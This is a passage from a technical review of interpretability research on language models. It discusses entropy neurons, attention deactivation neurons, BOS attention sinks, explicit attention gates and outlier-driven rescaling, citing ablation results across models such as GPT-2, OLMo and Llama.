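|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) | 98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) | 92.5 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) | 99 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) | 99 |

Ablating entropy neurons has the clearest effect on answers that matched neither the context nor the model's memory. In Phi-1.5, it moved 2.5% of these to the context's answer, but only 0.4% of the answers from memory. In three of the five models, it switched fewer answers from memory ("France") to the context ("Italy") than random ablations did. It should have switched more if entropy neurons held back copying in favor of memory. In Llama-3-8B, ablation also turned 3.1% of the answers that matched neither source into answers from memory, compared with 0.1% for the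 random sets.

Overall, ablation changed the category of at most 1% of answers in every model. The results for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B also fall short of the top 1% that Tighidet and colleagues describe as consistent across models. Their data support the claim that entropy neurons influence a small number of answers, but not that they generally suppress context.

Rescaling alone cannot explain the switches, because it does not change which token has the highest logit, and the researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks that token. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which use RMSNorm, the ablated neurons must have had some direct effect on the logits. In the other three models, the constants that LayerNorm adds after scaling could also have reordered tokens with similar logits. The experiment therefore measures side effects of these neurons rather than their main effect on confidence.

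The neurons themselves may also differ from those in GPT-2. In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons had lower weight norms than other neurons, so Tighidet and colleagues dropped the original definition's requirement of a high norm. A neuron with a small norm could still change the normalization scale if its activation were large enough, but they did not measure entropy. Kuleshova and colleagues provide some support from a related model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where ablating 10, 20 or 30 neurons selected by LogitVar alone lowered entropy. They did not hold the RMSNorm scale fixed, so how these neurons affect entropy remains untested.

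(The text of *Context Copying Modulation* gives Phi-1.5's 12 selected neurons as 1.5% of the last layer. The layer has 8,192 neurons, so the figure should be 1.5 per mille, or 0.15%, as the paper's appendix has it.)

### Larger models and reasoning models

Known ablation tests of entropy neurons have used models with at most 13 billion parameters. The three models in the retrieval experiments came from a group of six, the largest of which was LLaMA-2-13B-chat. No known study has tested entropy neurons while a model reasons step by step.

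Research on token frequencies has gone further. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied models with up to 405 billion parameters. In each, they found a single direction of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix turns into approximately the logarithms of the token frequencies. The component of the final normalized stream along this direction gives a number λ, which acts as an exponent:

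p(token) ∝ (token frequency)^λ × (contribution of the context)

When λ = 0, token frequencies have no influence through this direction. Liu and colleagues tracked λ through passages of text in Llama models and found that it fell as the context became more informative. The magnitude of λ was also lower in 12 of 13 models with extra training for reasoning or mathematics than in their base versions.

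Liu and colleagues argue that token frequency neurons are one of several kinds of component that write to this direction. Neuron 23.417 does not fit this account easily, since it moves predictions towards the token frequencies while suppressing common tokens. The study did not test entropy neurons, and λ cannot isolate their effect because a larger normalization scale shrinks both λ and the contribution of the context.

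In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the confidence that models state when asked to rate their own answers. They used Gemma 3 27B and a reasoning model, the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small. In Gemma, six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activations just after the answer explained 38%. Entropy neurons act on token probabilities, so their effect on stated confidence may be small, but the study did not test this.

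## Attention deactivation neurons: how a neuron weakens an attention head

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head can have little effect only by attending to tokens that contribute almost nothing to its output. The beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) can serve this purpose in GPT-2, where a given head gets the same output vector from BOS in every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the median head of GPT2-medium-a, the norm of this vector is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. They hypothesized that full attention to BOS deactivates a head, and that individual neurons control how much a head attends to BOS.

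### How attention to BOS shrinks a head's output

Let A be a head's attention to BOS at some position. The head's output then splits into two parts:

o = A · W_O v_BOS + (1 − A) · o_rest

Here o_rest is the output the head would produce if BOS were absent and the other tokens kept their relative shares of attention. If the BOS term is negligible, the head's output is approximately o_rest multiplied by 1 − A. Fu, Zeng and colleagues call this factor an implicit gate in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026).

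Suppose a head's attention to BOS is 0.5, and a neuron raises it to 0.9. The odds of BOS against all other tokens go from 1:1 to 9:1. Softmax weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the scaled score of BOS must rise by ln 9, or about 2.2, relative to the other tokens' scores. GPT-2 Medium divides the dot product of query and key by 8 to get the scaled score, so the dot product for BOS must rise by about 17.6 relative to the others. The total attention on the other tokens falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which cuts their contribution to the head's output fivefold.

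The same increase in the BOS attention score has a larger proportional effect on a head that already attends mostly to BOS. If BOS attention starts at 0.9, adding 2.2 to the score raises it to about 0.988 and cuts the head's remaining output to roughly an eighth. If it starts at 0.1, the same addition raises it to 0.5 and cuts the output by less than half.

In practice, BOS contributes a little to the head's output. If its output is 19.4 times smaller than o_rest and at right angles to it, raising the attention on BOS from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks the head's total output by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 5.

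### Scoring neurons by their effect on BOS attention

A neuron affects BOS attention by changing the head's query, and with it the query's dot product with the BOS key. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed, for each pair of neuron and head,

h = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k_BOS

where W_Q is the head's query matrix, k_BOS is the BOS key and w_out is scaled to length one. If h is positive, a positive activation should raise attention to BOS and weaken the head, which makes the neuron an attention deactivation neuron for that head. If h is negative, the neuron should strengthen the head, as an attention activation neuron.

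GPT2-medium-a has 98,304 neurons and 384 heads, so some pairs will score highly by chance. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the scores against those of random directions of the same length, but do not report how many pairs score higher than chance would produce.

The score h also leaves out the neuron's effect on tokens other than BOS. A neuron that raised every token's attention score equally would not change attention, however large its h. A neuron that raised some tokens' attention scores and lowered others' would redirect the head as well as weaken it. To act purely as a gate, a neuron must change the BOS attention score relative to the rest without changing the differences among the other tokens' scores.

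Fu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this is possible. In models with ordinary attention, they found that most queries cluster near the BOS key, while the keys of other tokens lie far from it. Pushing a query towards the BOS key should therefore increase attention to BOS relative to most other tokens. But they studied newer models than GPT-2 and did not examine neurons.

### Neuron 4.3594 and head L5H0

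Neuron 4.3594 has the highest score of any layer 4 neuron for L5H0 (head 0 of layer 5). Layer 5's heads read the residual stream right after layer 4's MLP writes to it, so no other component comes between the neuron and the head.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the pair with path ablation, which deleted the neuron's contribution to the input of L5H0 at one token position at a time. They sampled positions from the second half of the context to avoid spurious effects from short contexts. Where the neuron had a positive activation, deleting its contribution reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of the head's output, so the neuron weakens the head when it is active.

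This experiment used activations from real text, so in one respect it is better evidence than the first experiment on entropy neuron 23.945, which fixed the neuron's activation at chosen values. But part of the result follows from how the researchers chose the neuron, since a positive activation and a positive h together raise the BOS score. The experiment also showed that other tokens' scores did not rise enough to cancel this effect, and that the head's output shrank. The paper gives the size of these effects only in plots and describes no path ablations of random neurons for comparison.

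The appendix shows five more attention activation or deactivation neurons, each paired with a head. Neurons 14.411, 14.2335 and 14.1625 are all paired with L15H8, while 19.2509 is paired with L20H4 and 20.2114 with L22H7. Because several neurons can act on one head, ablating only one of them may understate how much the model depends on this kind of control.

The study does not identify what text activates these neurons or what L5H0 normally does. It also does not show whether weakening the head changes the model's predictions, because it measures effects only up to the head's output. All the examples come from GPT2-medium-a, so they do not show whether models trained from other seeds have equivalent neurons.

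### The same score in OLMo

Several groups have run ablations on entropy neurons in other models, but the only known direct follow-up on attention deactivation neurons is a small part of *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025). That paper computes the BOS score for OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 352,256 neurons. It scales both vectors to length one, which turns the score into a cosine similarity and makes it comparable across heads. The cutoff is a cosine similarity of about 0.71, positive or negative.

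Only 21 neurons passed. Chance can't explain even these, because a random direction in OLMo's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016 with a BOS key. However, 17 of them are also partition neurons, which raise the logits of one large group of tokens and lower those of another. Their alignment with a BOS key could be a by-product of that role.

OLMo's neurons also work differently from GPT-2's. Each one multiplies two readings of the stream, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A single neuron could therefore weaken a head at one token and strengthen it at another. Gerstner and Schütze guessed each neuron's usual sign from its weights and classified all 21 as deactivation neurons, but they concede that this method is not very reliable.

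Fourteen of the 21 neurons belong to a class that Gerstner and Schütze call depletion neurons, which detect a direction in the residual stream and subtract it. If the guessed signs are right, such a neuron may fire when the stream points away from a head's BOS key and push it back toward that key, which would weaken heads that are about to become active. This is an inference from weights alone, because they did not ablate the neurons or measure any change in attention.

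### Why heads attend to the first token

The idea that attention to the first token is a way of doing nothing is older than the GPT-2 study. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) described GPT-2's first token as a null token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traces the "no-op" reading to 2019 papers by Clark and colleagues and by Vig and Belinkov, four years before Xiao and colleagues introduced the term attention sink. It also cites Barbero and colleagues (2025), who found that Llama 3 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on BOS.

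*Function Induction and Task Generalization* identified a group of attention heads that help a model perform off-by-one addition. Many of these heads attended to BOS, mostly at positions that did not matter for the task. A head can evidently be active at one token and idle at another, and an attention deactivation neuron could control this kind of change.

Idle heads may also benefit the model. Each active head mixes information from other positions into the stream, and too much mixing over many layers could make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. Baroni and colleagues, citing Barbero's work, say attention sinks appear to help models avoid this by controlling how much information mixes.

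Two recent studies support the link between attention to BOS and its lack of content. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) examined a robot-control model that takes in images and language. In one early layer, BOS received 78% of the attention on average, compared with 1.2% for the image tokens and 11.2% for the language tokens. Its value vector had a norm of 0.73, while the medians for image and language tokens were 12.50 and 6.19. The pattern did not hold in the first layer, where the value norm of BOS was 10.64, about half that layer's image median, so attending to BOS there would not silence a head.

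*BOS Summary* (2026) describes an intervention on vision-language models that, in a single layer, let BOS receive information from the prompt, which it normally can't do. Later layers then attended less to BOS and more to the prompt in all five combinations of model and input type. Attention to BOS therefore depends on the token's state as well as its position. The BOS score relies on this state being constant, so a neuron tuned to the usual BOS key might lose some of its effect under this intervention.

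### Gates and learned sinks

Some newer models don't need the first token for this purpose. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number for each head to the softmax denominator. Fu and colleagues compare this to a sink with no value vector, so attention to it contributes exactly zero. Qwen3-Next instead multiplies each head's output by an explicit gate between 0 and 1, which it computes from the residual stream:

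G = sigmoid(x W_θ)

where W_θ is a learned vector for that head. Fu and colleagues show that attention to BOS in an ordinary model has the same mathematical form. The implicit gate 1 − A is the sigmoid of the other tokens' combined score minus the BOS score.

These designs would change how a neuron could weaken a head. In Qwen3-Next, the neuron could write against W_θ to lower the gate directly. In GPT-OSS, the sink's score doesn't depend on the query, so the neuron could not raise it and would have to lower the scores of the real tokens. No known study has looked for such neurons in either model.

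Other recent models still have sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each token attends only to selected blocks of the text, yet nearly every token selects the same early block.

### Heads that are almost always idle

If attention to BOS deactivates a head, removing the heads that attend mostly to BOS should reduce a model's performance only slightly. Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested this in four models in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). They ranked heads by average attention to BOS on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and removed the highest-ranking ones without retraining. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, along with perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text (lower is better).

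| Model | Share removed | Accuracy before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8%, 64.1% | 10.2, 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9%, 64.3% | 17.3, 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6%, 69.4% | 10.2, 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3%, 63.1% | 7.7, 20.6 |

Accuracy held up well in the first three models. In Llama, perplexity almost tripled and the MMLU score fell from 65.3% to 52.4%, so some of the removed heads were useful.

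A head's average attention to BOS doesn't show whether the head is always nearly idle or is idle most of the time but important on a few tokens. A head with an average of 0.9 might put 0.9 of its attention on BOS at every position, or put all of it there at nine positions out of ten and none at the tenth. Attention deactivation neurons matter most for heads that are only idle some of the time. Some of the heads removed from Llama may be like this, idle on multiple-choice questions but active on ordinary text, though Sok and colleagues did not test this.

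The model may still need the BOS token even where it doesn't need the heads. Sok and colleagues cite Barbero's finding that models trained with BOS can perform much worse without it. Once the token is removed, every head that attends to it when inactive must attend to other tokens instead, including heads that are inactive only some of the time.

### Neurons that create sinks

Neuron 4.3594 sends a head's attention to an existing sink, while other MLP components turn tokens into sinks. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* that some models create additional sinks partway through the network, often from tokens with little meaning of their own.

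In DeepSeek-14B, these tokens look normal until layer 22. That layer's MLP then adds a very large vector that points in almost exactly the same direction as the BOS token's hidden state, and later tokens begin to attend to them. The longer the added vector, the more attention the new sink draws and the more layers it lasts, from two to 22. The new sinks appear where attention to BOS is weakest, so they may compensate for that weakness. Wong and colleagues found such sinks in several Qwen model families but not in Llama 3.1 or Phi-4.

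An MLP that creates a sink changes the key and value of one token, which can affect every later token and many heads, whereas an attention deactivation neuron changes the query at the current token, so its immediate effect is on where heads attend from that position. Wong and colleagues traced the new sinks to whole MLP modules and did not identify individual neurons. GPT2-medium-a has at least 105 neurons that fire on BOS itself. These could help make BOS a sink, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether they do.

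In GPT-2, the BOS sink also goes with an unusually long vector. Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium grows to about 3,600, while in their version without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. Yet most of the sinks survived. The share of heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. Sinks therefore don't depend entirely on LayerNorm or on a very large first-token norm. (The paper gives no sink rate for the fine-tuned control, so ordinary fine-tuning may account for some of the drop.)

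### Sinks as a form of rescaling

Entropy neurons and attention deactivation neurons both add to a part that later components barely use, which shrinks everything else because a normalization step fixes the total. An entropy neuron writes to the effective null space, and since the length of the final residual stream is fixed, the rest of the stream shrinks. An attention deactivation neuron increases the attention to BOS, and since the attention weights have a fixed sum, the attention to other tokens shrinks.

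Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, base a general theory on this idea, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. They compare attention sinks with residual sinks, which are a few fixed entries of the residual stream that are very large at almost every token. A residual sink raises the root mean square by which RMSNorm divides, so all the other entries shrink. RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which is tiny for the outlier. In one model, most gains were close to 1, but the outlier's went as low as 0.004. The outlier therefore rescales the other entries but contributes little itself, just as BOS receives much attention but contributes little because its value vector is small.

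Suppose the outlier makes up a share s of the vector's total length, its gain is zero and the other gains are equal. The rest of the vector then shrinks by a factor of

√(1 − s²)

The same formula describes an entropy neuron if s is the share of the length in the null space. The factor for attention is 1 − A because the softmax fixes a sum rather than a sum of squares.

Qiu and colleagues tested their theory by training models of 2 billion parameters with different designs. Capping the entries of the residual stream at 100 made training fail. Replacing normalization with a function that treats each entry separately reduced the outliers but raised the final loss by 0.259. Adding explicit gates to attention reduced the largest entries from about 6,000 to 2,800 and the loss by 0.007. Gates after the normalization layers reduced both further. Models seem to need some way to rescale their activations,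 and they rely less on outliers when the architecture provides one.

These experiments concern whole architectures and do not test either kind of neuron. The paper doesn't cite Gurnee and colleagues or the later work on entropy neurons. Residual sinks also differ from entropy neurons because they stay large across almost all tokens and inputs, whereas an entropy neuron's activation varies with the text. If the two kinds of neuron exist because models lack a direct way to rescale, models trained with explicit gates should have fewer or weaker ones, which an experiment could test.
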